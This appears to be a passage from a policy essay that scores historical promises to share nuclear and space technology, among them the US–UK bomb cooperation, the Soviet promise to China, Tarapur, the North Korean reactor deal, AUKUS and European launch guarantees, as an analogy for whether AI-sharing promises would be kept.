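Civilian nuclear help makes weapons cheaper, which matters most in a crisis. Suppose a bomb programme would cost a state 100 from scratch, or 60 with civilian help. In quiet years the state values a bomb at 40, so it builds nothing either way. If a neighbour then threatens it and the value rises to 80, it builds a bomb only if it has had the help. The physicist John Holdren, whom Miller quotes, called the result "an irresistible temptation" under provocation too weak to justify starting from scratch.

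The recipient in this example was honest when it signed, so a thorough check of its intentions could have found nothing wrong. The danger came from a later crisis. Fuhrmann (2009) argues in *Spreading Temptation* that the record fits this pattern, because countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially when they faced security threats.

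Scholars on this side disagree about which kinds of nuclear help are dangerous. Matthew Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) concentrates on sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. On this view, a supplier could withhold those plants and keep sharing reactors and training. But Fuhrmann argues that even training scientists or supplying research reactors raises the risk of proliferation.

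Sharing may also unsettle a recipient's neighbours. GAO reported that Argentina's wish to keep level with Brazil influenced its interest in reprocessing. And if suppliers favour the enemies of their enemies, as Fuhrmann found, their help goes to states that already have someone to fear, and these are the states most likely to face a crisis. Defenders of sharing could reply that fear might explain both the help and the weapons programme.

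Miller accepts that civilian nuclear programmes make it technically easier to build a bomb, but argues that they make it politically harder. A country that builds power reactors buys from foreign firms, employs scientists whom intelligence agencies can watch, and usually has to admit inspectors. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly succeeded in stopping exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in tightening the safeguards on them. A state that wants a bomb may therefore do better without a power programme. In 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme in Iraq and thought that a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor. Iraq was already pursuing enrichment in secret, and by the Gulf War of 1990–91 it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon.

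A power programme also gives a government more to lose if it is caught building a bomb, because few countries can supply the fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear energy programmes but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Miller studies only programmes to generate electricity, while Fuhrmann counts cooperation of every kind. India made its explosive with plutonium from a research reactor, which falls outside Miller's definition. Both could be right if research reactors and training spread skills without creating the dependence that comes with a national power supply.

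### Why the two objections pull apart

Critics can hardly argue that the same delivery gave a recipient both too little to matter and enough to be dangerous. If promises usually fail, recipients get too little to change their behaviour, so sharing mostly achieves nothing and is unlikely to spread weapons. If promises are usually kept and the technology tempts recipients, the problem is that sharing does far too much.

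The two views are compatible when they concern different things. Doubts about a supplier's promises apply mainly to products, because the supplier can stop shipping them. The fear of spreading weapons applies mainly to know-how, because the supplier cannot take it back. India kept the know-how it had gained before 1974 but then struggled to get the fuel it had bought.

The remedies also conflict. A leading state can make its promise to share more believable by giving up its power to cut off supply, but sharing is safer if it keeps that power and uses it when it suspects cheating, as Miller's argument also requires. Congress chose safety in 1978, which made the United States look less reliable. French officials thought this choice might not even improve safety, because denying countries technology could push them to develop their own.

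Suppliers can partly solve this problem by setting out in advance the grounds for cutting off supply, so that a recipient that obeys the rules knows its supply is secure. This would not have helped India, which had not accepted the new rules, and it depends on later governments not changing the rules.

### What evidence can decide

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much independence a poor country should trade for electricity. Much of the rest is about factual questions that the historical record can at least partly answer.

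1. How often did leading states deliver what they promised? A low rate would support the critics who doubt such promises, particularly if deliveries stopped after elections or as the lead widened. Even a fairly high rate might not be enough for a close rival, which by the break-even calculation needs near-certainty.
2. What did the conditions do? Conditions known at the signing may have reassured both sides, while those added later may have driven recipients to other suppliers or to self-reliance. If safeguards and the threat of a cut-off restrained recipients, Miller's case becomes much stronger.
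3. Did racing slow? This means asking whether rivals who received offers built fewer weapons, and whether countries that received civilian technology sought the bomb more or less often than similar countries that did not.
4. Is AI similar enough for any of this to carry over? A company can switch off remote access to a model within hours, whereas a copied model is as hard to recall as a trained engineer. Patell and Guest also note that a small lead in AI may compound into a much larger one. If it does, a trailing state's threat to resume racing could fade faster than it did with nuclear weapons, and with it the leader's main reason to keep its word.

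## Were nuclear promises kept?

In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met in Quebec and agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. British scientists had concluded two years earlier that a bomb was feasible, but Britain could not afford to build the plants needed to make one during the war. The first nuclear promises were therefore about weapons, and promises about reactors and fuel came a decade later.

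### Weapons knowledge for Britain

Britain accepted strict terms in the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943). Britain and the United States would not use the bomb against each other, and neither would use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without the other's consent. Churchill also gave up any claim to postwar commercial advantages beyond what the American president considered fair. In return, scientists working on the same part of the project would have "full and effective interchange" of information. For large plants, the agreement promised only the exchanges needed to finish the bomb quickly.

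The United States largely kept this promise. About two dozen scientists from Britain's mission worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The Americans excluded the British from the plutonium plant at Hanford, as the promise's wording allowed.

In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders went much further. According to the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944), "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes was to continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it.

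Roosevelt died seven months later. In November 1945 his successor, Harry Truman, signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation", but the governments soon disagreed about what it meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department adviser Arneson, recounts the quarrel. Britain had decided to build reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was entitled to the results. Truman replied that the memorandum covered only basic science and that he would not have signed it if it had promised help with building plants. American negotiators also worried that a new agreement would disturb talks at the United Nations on international control of atomic energy.

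The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Atomic Archive, 1946), which Congress passed and which became law that August, allowed the sharing of industrial information only after "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive use existed. Most members of Congress knew nothing of the secret Quebec and Hyde Park documents. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act, later told Churchill that it would not have become law if the senators had seen the Quebec text.

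Britain still had some leverage through uranium ore. From July 1946 the two countries split new supplies equally, so ore piled up in Britain while American plants ran short. In January 1948 Britain, the United States and Canada agreed on new terms. The United States got most of the ore, the Quebec Agreement lapsed, and the three countries kept exchanging information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. Arneson conceded that the United States shared less than Britain wanted, and blamed the 1946 Act.

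Britain tested its own atomic bomb off Australia in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2164*, the president may share military nuclear information with a country that makes "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence. To receive weapon designs, an ally must also have made substantial progress on weapons by itself, and at the time only Britain met that requirement. The United States therefore resumed sharing this knowledge with Britain only after Britain had shown that it could build the weapons without American help.

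The new agreement entered into force in August 1958, according to the UK Parliament's *UK's nuclear deterrence capabilities examined by Lords Committee* (2024). It is the best-kept large promise in the nuclear record. In 2024 the two governments removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

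### The Soviet promise to China

In October 1957 the Soviet Union secretly promised to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make more, along with missiles and help with nuclear plants. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted Mao Zedong's support at a meeting of communist parties in Moscow the following month. The Soviet Union did not ask for inspections, but it seems to have made political loyalty a condition. This became clearer in 1958, when Mao angrily rejected Soviet proposals for a joint submarine fleet and a naval radio station on Chinese soil.

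Moscow supplied a research reactor, a cyclotron (a particle accelerator for research), short-range missiles and much of the equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. But in June 1959 the Soviet leadership told Beijing that it would not send the sample bomb, because this could harm its talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. In July 1960 it recalled all its experts from China, and nearly 1,400 left within weeks. Chinese engineers finished the Lanzhou plant themselves. China code-named its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal, and exploded its first bomb, made with uranium from Lanzhou, in October 1964.

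The best-known evidence for the promise and the refusal is a statement the Chinese government published in August 1963, during a bitter quarrel with Moscow. In its reply, the Soviet government complained that Beijing had revealed defence secrets but did not deny the account.

In both cases the leading state used negotiations with others as a reason to withhold weapons knowledge from an ally. Washington cited the talks on international control, and Moscow cited the test ban talks. Both allies had already made some progress towards their own bombs, so the refusals delayed them but did not stop them.

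### Reactors, fuel and training

Eisenhower's 1953 speech was partly an offer to Moscow, but in practice it mostly affected countries that wanted reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the United States sign cooperation agreements with them. Each partner had to promise not to use American material or equipment for weapons, and not to pass either on without permission. Turkey signed the first agreement in 1955. Like other early partners, it could lease no more than six kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in fuel enriched to at most 20 per cent.

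In June 1955 Eisenhower promised friendly countries half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000 each. The promise was specific enough for anyone to check, and more than twenty countries received a grant. The United States also trained many of the engineers who ran the reactors.

In 1956 Eisenhower also promised the future IAEA 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, while the Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. Members hardly used the American offer, because Washington sold them the same uranium directly under bilateral agreements and most buyers preferred to deal with the supplier. The promise stayed open but largely unused, so Washington lost nothing by keeping it.

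The agency had little fuel to distribute, so it focused on training, equipment and expert visits, which it calls technical cooperation. Members set a target each year for voluntary contributions, so this is one of the few parts of the nuclear bargain with a specific amount and a deadline.

| Year | Target for voluntary contributions (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 1962 | $2 million |
| 1980 | $10 million |
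| 1990 | $45 million |
| 2000 | $73 million |
| 2019 | €86 million |

The target stayed at $2 million for most of the 1960s, and members regularly failed to reach even that. In the 2010s they usually paid more than nine-tenths of a much higher target. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real growth was smaller than it looks. By 2019 the agency was running projects in nearly 150 countries, up from a few dozen in its early years. Most were in areas such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and radiation safety.

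The €86 million comes to less than €600,000 per country, while a large power reactor costs billions. Countries have mostly received the technical cooperation they were promised, but the promise was modest. The help comes with few conditions. Any member may apply, including countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as long as it uses the help for peaceful purposes and accepts safeguards where the project requires them.

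The idea of an international fuel bank came back half a century after Eisenhower's speech. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million for a reserve of reactor fuel if governments added $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan contributed the money. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved the plan in 2010, Kazakhstan agreed to host the bank in 2015, and the first fuel arrived at a plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk in October 2019.

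The bank holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to load one large reactor. A country can buy from it at market prices if its normal supply fails for non-commercial reasons, provided the country has comprehensive safeguards and no unresolved inspection problems. No country has yet asked to buy, so the guarantee is untested. The 66-year delay was partly due to a lack of demand, because most reactor operators could buy fuel on the open market and many developing countries suspected that the bank would become an excuse to deny them enrichment plants.

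### The United States closes its order book, 1974

In the early 1970s most of the world's new power reactors needed enriched uranium, and the three plants that enriched it for export on a large scale all belonged to the US Atomic Energy Commission. According to a 1975 GAO report, the commission's policy was to assure foreign customers of fuel for a reactor's working life, on the same terms as American buyers. Cooperation agreements promised foreign countries "equitable" access, and American officials had told Congress and other governments that this meant first come, first served.

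Until May 1973, customers had usually signed contracts about a year before the first delivery. The commission then began requiring them to sign eight years ahead and commit to buying for at least ten years. Anyone who wanted deliveries to start between July 1978 and June 1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974.

European utilities held back at first, because the Urenco and Eurodif consortia were already planning plants in Europe. By the end of May 1974 they had indicated they would order fuel for only seven reactors, but a month later they had submitted 33 formal requests. GAO listed several possible causes for the rush, including the oil crisis, which had sped up nuclear programmes in France and elsewhere, and doubts about whether the European plants would open on time.

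The commission could not meet all the requests. Its plants could fuel reactors with a combined capacity of about 290,000 megawatts, or 320,000 if it ran the plants differently. It had already signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000. In June it stopped signing contracts. It made exceptions for one reactor in Egypt, one in Israel and two in Iran, because President Richard Nixon had promised them fuel.

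Under a strict first-come rule, Japan would have received 25 of the 27 standard contracts it requested, and Western Europe only one of 33. The commission instead moved six contracts from Japan, giving two each to France and Germany and one each to Spain and Puerto Rico. All 15 American requests, including Puerto Rico's, received standard contracts, but only 33 of the 78 foreign ones did.

The United States offered the other 45 foreign customers conditional contracts, which would take effect only if American regulators approved recycling plutonium as reactor fuel. Recycling would free some enrichment capacity. Nixon announced that the United States would fill these orders in any case. The regulators never approved recycling, because President Jimmy Carter turned against it in 1977. Some holders of conditional contracts then used their right to withdraw.

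The shortage was partly an illusion. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), the transcript of a public meeting, Bill Voigt, the Energy Department official in charge of uranium, agreed with a commissioner that it had been clear customers could not use the fuel as fast as they had ordered it. In 1975 the government had let customers postpone or cancel orders without penalty. It had also been slow to plan new plants because it wanted private companies to take over enrichment, a proposal Congress rejected.

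By July 1979 German utilities had ended contracts for six reactors and a Spanish utility for one, worth about $1 billion in total. The Germans moved to Urenco and the Spanish buyer to Eurodif, even though the American price was about a quarter lower. Voigt accepted that the German government had pressed its utilities to support Urenco. But the utilities had also told him they doubted they could get their fuel out of the United States. One said it was legally bound to supply power and could be sued if it failed.

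By then they also had the 1978 Act to worry about, so it is hard to say how much damage the 1974 closure did on its own. Urenco and Eurodif both existed before the closure, but it probably helped their governments justify the cost. GAO warned in 1975 that the United States could lose the influence over other countries' nuclear policies that it had as the dominant supplier, and the US share of the world's enrichment capacity did later collapse.

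Countries that already had contracts kept their claim to fuel, but for others "equitable access" meant a place in a queue whose order the supplier could change. The United States had therefore cut back its promise.

### New conditions on old contracts: Tarapur

General Electric built two reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, which began producing power in 1969. Under the 1963 agreement, the United States would sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed for thirty years, and India would run it only on that fuel. India also accepted safeguards on the station and promised to use the fuel only for peaceful purposes. It did not agree to inspections of its other nuclear facilities.

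India refused to open those facilities as the 1978 Act required, arguing that an American law could not alter an international agreement. The Act's grace period ended in March 1980, and in May the regulators unanimously refused to license two shipments of fuel totaling about 38 tons. Carter overruled them. He argued that a refusal could lead India to consider itself free of its own commitments, including the safeguards on Tarapur and the need for American consent to reprocess the spent fuel. The House voted 298 to 98 to block the sale, but the Senate let it through, 48 to 46.

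The shipments went ahead, but neither government expected the arrangement to last. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed that France would take over the supply, eleven years before the American commitment ran out. France supplied the fuel until 1993, by which time it too required safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities. India then turned to China and later to Russia. It kept Tarapur under inspection throughout.

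The United States had promised to supply Tarapur's fuel itself, and it stopped because of a condition that Congress added fifteen years after the signing. This is a clear case of a promise cut back, even though the plant never closed for lack of fuel and Washington helped to find the replacement. It also shows a practical limit on a supplier's power to add conditions. India could find other sellers, so the United States lost a customer and gained no inspections.

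### The reactors promised to North Korea

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. The United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, totalling about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003, and for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. North Korea would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, which could produce plutonium for bombs. It would have to satisfy the IAEA's inspectors before it received the key nuclear components, and dismantle the frozen plants by the time both new reactors were finished.

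The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to run the reactor project, which they estimated would cost $4.6 billion. South Korea agreed to pay about 70 per cent of this and Japan about $1 billion. The United States did not plan to pay for the reactors. The promise therefore depended on the South Korean and Japanese governments and parliaments, as well as on Congress, which paid for most of the oil.

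Delays began almost immediately. North Korea objected to reactors of South Korean design. In 1996 a North Korean submarine carrying commandos ran aground on the South's coast, and in 1998 Japan suspended its contributions for a time after the North fired a rocket over it. The partners also argued about how to share the costs, and Congress was often late with money for oil. KEDO began preparing the site in 1997 and poured the first concrete for a reactor building in August 2002. By then the first reactor could not have been ready until about 2008.

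In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. KEDO, the consortium building the reactors, stopped its oil shipments the next month, after delivering about 3.5 million tonnes. North Korea expelled the international inspectors, restarted its Yongbyon reactor and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO suspended construction in late 2003 and ended the project in 2006, when the reactors were about a third complete and the partners had spent about $1.5 billion. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

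Who broke the deal is still disputed. Defenders of the American position say that a secret enrichment programme violated North Korea's commitments, so Washington owed it nothing more. North Korea's defenders point out that the 2003 date for the reactors was out of reach well before the accusation. Both points are probably right. If the reactors had been on schedule in 2002, stopping work on them would not count as breaking the promise. But they were at least five years late, for reasons only partly North Korea's fault, and none was ever finished, so the reactor promise counts as broken. The oil promise counts as cut back, because most of the oil arrived, though often late.

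### Agreements that never led to a reactor

More than twenty countries, including Jordan, Ghana, Nigeria and Morocco, have signed nuclear power agreements with a supplier state but never begun to build a power reactor. Most of these cases are not broken promises, although critics sometimes cite them as evidence that suppliers don't deliver.

These agreements mostly permit trade. No supplier has promised to build anything until a contract or a similar document names a reactor. Reaching that stage can take many years, because the buyer has to find a site, set up a regulator, train staff and borrow several billion dollars.

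Recipients also often cancel projects themselves. Jordan chose Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, in 2013 to build two reactors, but dropped the plan in 2018 after they could not agree on financing. In 2016, Vietnam's parliament cancelled plants that Russia and Japan were due to build, largely because of their cost, and the government revived the plan eight years later.

These cases do bear on the suppliers' record in one respect. Politicians often present an agreement as if it guaranteed a reactor, and some of them know that the buyer cannot afford one. Such an announcement may win diplomatic favour while committing the supplier to almost nothing. But because it gives no quantity or date, we cannot score it as a promise kept or broken.

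### What the United States now promises on enrichment

For decades after India's test, the United States tried to keep enrichment and reprocessing from spreading to more countries. Its strictest agreement was with the United Arab Emirates in 2009. The Emirates renounced both technologies and accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. In return the country could buy reactors freely, and South Korean companies built four there, using some American technology. The agreement also let the Emirates ask for new terms if the United States gave another country in the region a better deal.

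The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear agreement in July 2026 that does not ban enrichment. The two countries will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense (Davenport 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). If the study finds that it does, the United States might build and run a plant itself to keep the technology from Saudi officials. If the study finds that it does not, Saudi Arabia could reportedly pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years. The United States has never before supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement.

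The conditions are looser than usual in other ways too. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the deal would permit enrichment up to 20 per cent and does not require the Additional Protocol. The bilateral safeguards agreement that takes the Protocol's place seems to cover only sites where the two countries work together. Two letters on how to carry out the deal remain classified. In the Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright says the agreements uphold "the highest standards" of non-proliferation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the stricter terms the Emirates accepted.

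Within a day of Wright signing the deal, President Donald Trump wrote that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The text that the administration sent to Congress does not mention this condition, but White House officials insist that it still applies, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The paper forecast that the agreement would enter into force in December 2026, but said that the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could make it difficult to carry out. The agreement permits trade and promises only a study, so the counting rule excludes it. Still, the added condition gives Saudi planners reason to doubt that American terms would last thirty years.

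South Korea has waited longer to enrich uranium. Its current nuclear agreement with the United States took effect in November 2015 for twenty years (Orta 2026, *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*). The agreement created a joint commission to look for "appropriate options" for enriching uranium up to 20 per cent in South Korea (Davenport 2026, *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*), but ten years later the country still could not enrich.

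In October 2025 Trump and President Lee Jae Myung agreed on a more ambitious pledge. IPFM's *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025) quotes the White House text, in which the United States "supports the process that will lead to" South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses, subject to American law. The two governments held talks in June 2026 and in September were still discussing how to revise the agreement, according to The Korea Times' *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (2026). The pledge gives no date or amount, so it does not count either, because Washington could support the process for many years without breaking its word.

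The same text approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. Seoul wants to launch the first in the mid-2030s and to make the low-enriched fuel itself. This will need a separate agreement, because the existing one covers only civilian uses.

### Submarines for Australia

The American promise to Australia is much more specific. Under a 2023 plan for the AUKUS pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, Australia would buy three American Virginia-class submarines in the 2030s, with an option to buy two more. Australia is to receive the reactors as sealed units that it will not need to refuel, and has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for them. It is also paying about $3 billion to expand American shipyards.

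The main risk is that the United States does not have enough submarines for itself. The American navy ordered two Virginia-class boats a year from 2011 to 2024, and one in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). Shipyards finish only 1.2 to 1.3 a year and would need to finish 2.33 to supply both navies, according to an analysis by the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. In December 2023 Congress authorised the sales to Australia, but required the president to certify before each transfer that it would not weaken America's undersea forces. A Pentagon review endorsed the pact in December 2025, and Dawn's *After review, Pentagon confirms submarine sales to Australia* reports that sales will begin in 2032.

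In May 2026 the plan changed from two used submarines, in 2032 and 2035, and reportedly a new one in 2038, to three used ones on the same dates. A used boat has about 23 years of service left, compared with 33 for a new one, so Australia's third could retire around 2061 instead of 2071. The Australian government presented the change as its own choice, made to simplify training and maintenance. If so, the United States has not cut anything back. But the change also eases pressure on American shipyards, and an outsider cannot easily tell which government wanted it more. The promise remains untested because the first submarine is not due until 2032.

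### The treaty review of 2026

Nuclear trade and assistance have partly fit the duty to share in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that could pay have usually been able to buy reactors and fuel, and the IAEA has given small amounts of help to nearly every country. But suppliers have withheld enrichment and reprocessing technology from almost every country that did not already have it, and have tightened the conditions on other nuclear exports.

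The conference that reviewed the treaty in May 2026 offered little new evidence on sharing. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes disputes over disarmament, the war in Ukraine and Iran. Successive drafts weakened the language on disarmament the most, dropping calls for a no-first-use pledge and for a successor to the last American-Russian arms treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain if they neglected their own. The conference's president called the failure to reach consensus "disastrous", according to the Arms Control Association. If countries without nuclear weapons lose faith in the treaty, the cause is more likely to be unkept promises on disarmament than reactors they never received.

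### The outcome of each promise

The table scores the promises that were specific enough to fail. A promise whose delivery date has not arrived counts as untested.

| Promise | Main conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US to Britain, 1943: wartime exchange on the bomb | Consent before use; US sets post-war commercial terms | Kept |
| US to Britain, 1944: full collaboration after the war | Ends only by joint agreement | Broken |
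| US to Britain, 1958: weapons data and materials | British contribution to joint defence and progress on its own weapons | Kept |
| USSR to China, 1957: sample bomb and data to copy it | No inspections; political loyalty implied | Broken |
| USSR to China, 1957: nuclear plants and experts | As above | Cut back |
| US to friendly states, 1955: research reactor grants | Peaceful use | Kept |
| US to the IAEA, 1956: 5,000 kg of uranium-235 | Agency safeguards | Untested |
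| IAEA members, yearly: technical cooperation targets | Peaceful use; safeguards where relevant | Cut back |
| IAEA fuel bank, 2010: emergency reactor fuel | Comprehensive safeguards; market price | Untested |
| US to foreign utilities, to 1974: equitable access to enrichment | Long-term contracts from 1973 | Cut back |
| US to India, 1963: fuel for Tarapur for thirty years | Safeguards on the station; on all facilities after 1978 | Cut back |
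| US to North Korea, 1994: two reactors by 2003 | Freeze at Yongbyon; inspections before key parts | Broken |
| US to North Korea, 1994: fuel oil each year | Freeze at Yongbyon | Cut back |
| US to Australia, 2023: three submarines from 2032 | No enrichment or reprocessing; US president certifies each sale | Untested |

Some of these scores are debatable. The exchange of information with Britain never stopped completely after 1946, so a lenient judge could rate the 1944 promise as "cut back" rather than "broken". It counts as broken here because Britain received none of the weapons knowledge that the promise was mainly about, and the 1958 agreement was a new bargain with a country that already had the bomb. The technical cooperation targets would count as kept if judged only on the last two decades.

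The count also depends on how promises are divided. The Soviet accord of 1957 and the North Korean deal of 1994 each take up two rows, because in each case the recipient got part of one thing it was promised and none of another. If each were scored as a single promise, both would count as cut back, and the number of broken promises would fall from three to one.

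## Were space promises kept?

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (United Nations, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*) is much like the duty to share in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It says that the exploration and use of space must be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development. It does not specify any service, amount or date.

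Developing countries on the UN's space committee later pressed for a firmer commitment. They obtained the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on International Cooperation in the Exploration and Use of Outer Space* (1996), which members adopted without a vote. It is not binding, and it leaves states free to decide every aspect of their cooperation. Benkö and Schrogl (1996), in *The 1996 UN-Declaration on "Space Benefits"*, called it an authoritative interpretation of the treaty's principle of cooperation and said in their subtitle that the North–South debate was ending. The richer countries had largely won that debate, since no country can use the declaration to claim a particular technology.

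Satellite services have spread widely. Grosselin argues that American governments from Eisenhower to Johnson put collaboration with newly independent countries ahead of short-term profit from communications satellites, and developing countries were soon building ground stations to use the satellites. Rockets have spread much less, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can be modified to carry a nuclear warhead.

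### Launches for European satellites

In the 1960s European firms could build communications satellites, but Europe had no rocket that could lift them to the high orbit they needed. The United States had such rockets, but it had reason to be careful about launching competitors to Intelsat, an international consortium set up in 1964 to run a single worldwide satellite network. The United States dominated Intelsat through the American company Comsat, which held 61 per cent at the start, against 30 per cent for all of Europe. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson approved a directive against giving help that would significantly encourage rival systems.

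France and West Germany were meanwhile developing a pair of satellites called Symphonie. Each would relay two television channels or several hundred telephone channels, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*. In 1968 the two countries asked NASA, the American space agency, to launch them. NASA agreed, for a fee, on the condition that both sides accept that the project was experimental. Symphonie's directors took this to mean that the United States would refuse to launch any commercial successor. Some American officials also worried that a looser launch policy would help the Soviet Union develop Intersputnik, its rival to Intelsat, according to a declassified memorandum in the National Archives.

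A better offer came in October 1970, when U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, wrote to Théo Lefèvre, the Belgian minister who negotiated for Europe. Johnson said the United States would launch European satellites for any peaceful purpose consistent with existing agreements. It would launch a regional communications satellite unless Intelsat's members found against it, regardless of how the United States voted. The offer was preliminary and depended on Europe taking a substantial part in the American space programme after Apollo.

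Comsat complained in December, and the terms changed within weeks. In January 1971 Johnson told the company's president, in a *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, that a European system would now need the approval of two-thirds of Intelsat's members. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a majority if the United States objected. Intelsat had 77 members, so if all of them voted, Europe now needed 52 votes to protect its launch, up from 26.

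The Europeans were being asked to give up their own rocket in return for this guarantee. In a *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, William Rogers called their demand for assured launches the most difficult political issue in the talks. That August, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger ordered the State Department to stop tying launches to work on the post-Apollo programme, in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The Intelsat vote was harder to remove. In NASA's *Items of Interest* (1971), deputy administrator George Low noted that two White House officials called it a "blatant U.S. veto", and that Johnson replied that Comsat would not accept anything looser.

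Europe's own rocket failed in November 1971 and European governments cancelled it in April 1973, which left France and West Germany with little choice. In June 1974 they confirmed that their Symphonie satellites were experimental and agreed to follow Intelsat's decisions if the satellites ever became operational. American rockets launched them in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* reports that the two governments used them for experiments and humanitarian work. The United States kept its 1974 agreement, but the terms ruled out the commercial network that many Europeans had hoped for.

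By then Europe had decided to build another rocket. In December 1972 its ministers backed a French design, later named Ariane, and France offered to pay about 60 per cent of the development cost. Ariane first flew in December 1979 and later won more than half of the world's commercial launches.

American terms were probably not the only reason Europe built Ariane. In October 1972, *Information Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Stoessel)* reported that France wanted to launch any satellite it wished and might also hope to improve its military missiles. No American guarantee would have satisfied those aims. But the memorandum also reported that the West Germans had told Washington that firmer guarantees might convince other European governments that they could do without a rocket. France needed partners to pay the other 40 per cent of Ariane's cost, so weak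 American promises may have had more effect on who paid than on whether France tried to build it.

### The offer after Apollo

In October 1969, three months after the first Moon landing, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, invited Europe to help develop the agency's planned next projects, which included a space station, a reusable shuttle, a nuclear-powered rocket and a "tug" to move satellites from the shuttle to higher orbits. Earlier American offers had covered scientific research, but this one extended to technology with commercial and military value.

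Paine hoped that Europe would stop spending money on rockets that NASA considered obsolete. The United States asked Europe to contribute at least 10 per cent of the shuttle's development cost, or about $1 billion over ten years. Lefèvre pointed out that this was roughly what Europe would spend on its own launcher. American officials had also hoped that space cooperation would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to involve other countries in space technology so that they would put less effort into nuclear systems. France was an obvious target, but it kept developing nuclear missiles and first tested one in 1967.

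Sebesta (1995), in *United States–European Space Cooperation in the Post-Apollo Programme*, describes how the offer shrank. By June 1972, the only shuttle parts still open to Europe were the tail, wing flaps, landing gear and cargo door. At a meeting in Washington that month, the State Department's Herman Pollack admitted that the conditions attached to even these parts were discouraging. He also ruled out the space tug, which surprised the Europeans, who had expected to learn the most from it. This left a laboratory that would ride in the shuttle's cargo bay, later called Spacelab.

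The official explanation was technical: nobody knew when the tug would be built. It was never built. Low gave other reasons in his private notes from that spring, which NASA later published. White House staff feared that too much technology would pass to Europe, a concern Low thought was probably not valid. They also feared that a European partner could hold up the programme. Low wrote that the State Department felt NASA had "strung them along".

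*European Participation in the Post-Apollo Program, 1972*, a chapter of *NASA in the World* by the historian John Krige and colleagues, describes the result as a victory for "clean technological interfaces". With a clean interface, each partner pays for and builds a self-contained part. The parts have to fit together, but neither side needs to learn how the other's part works.

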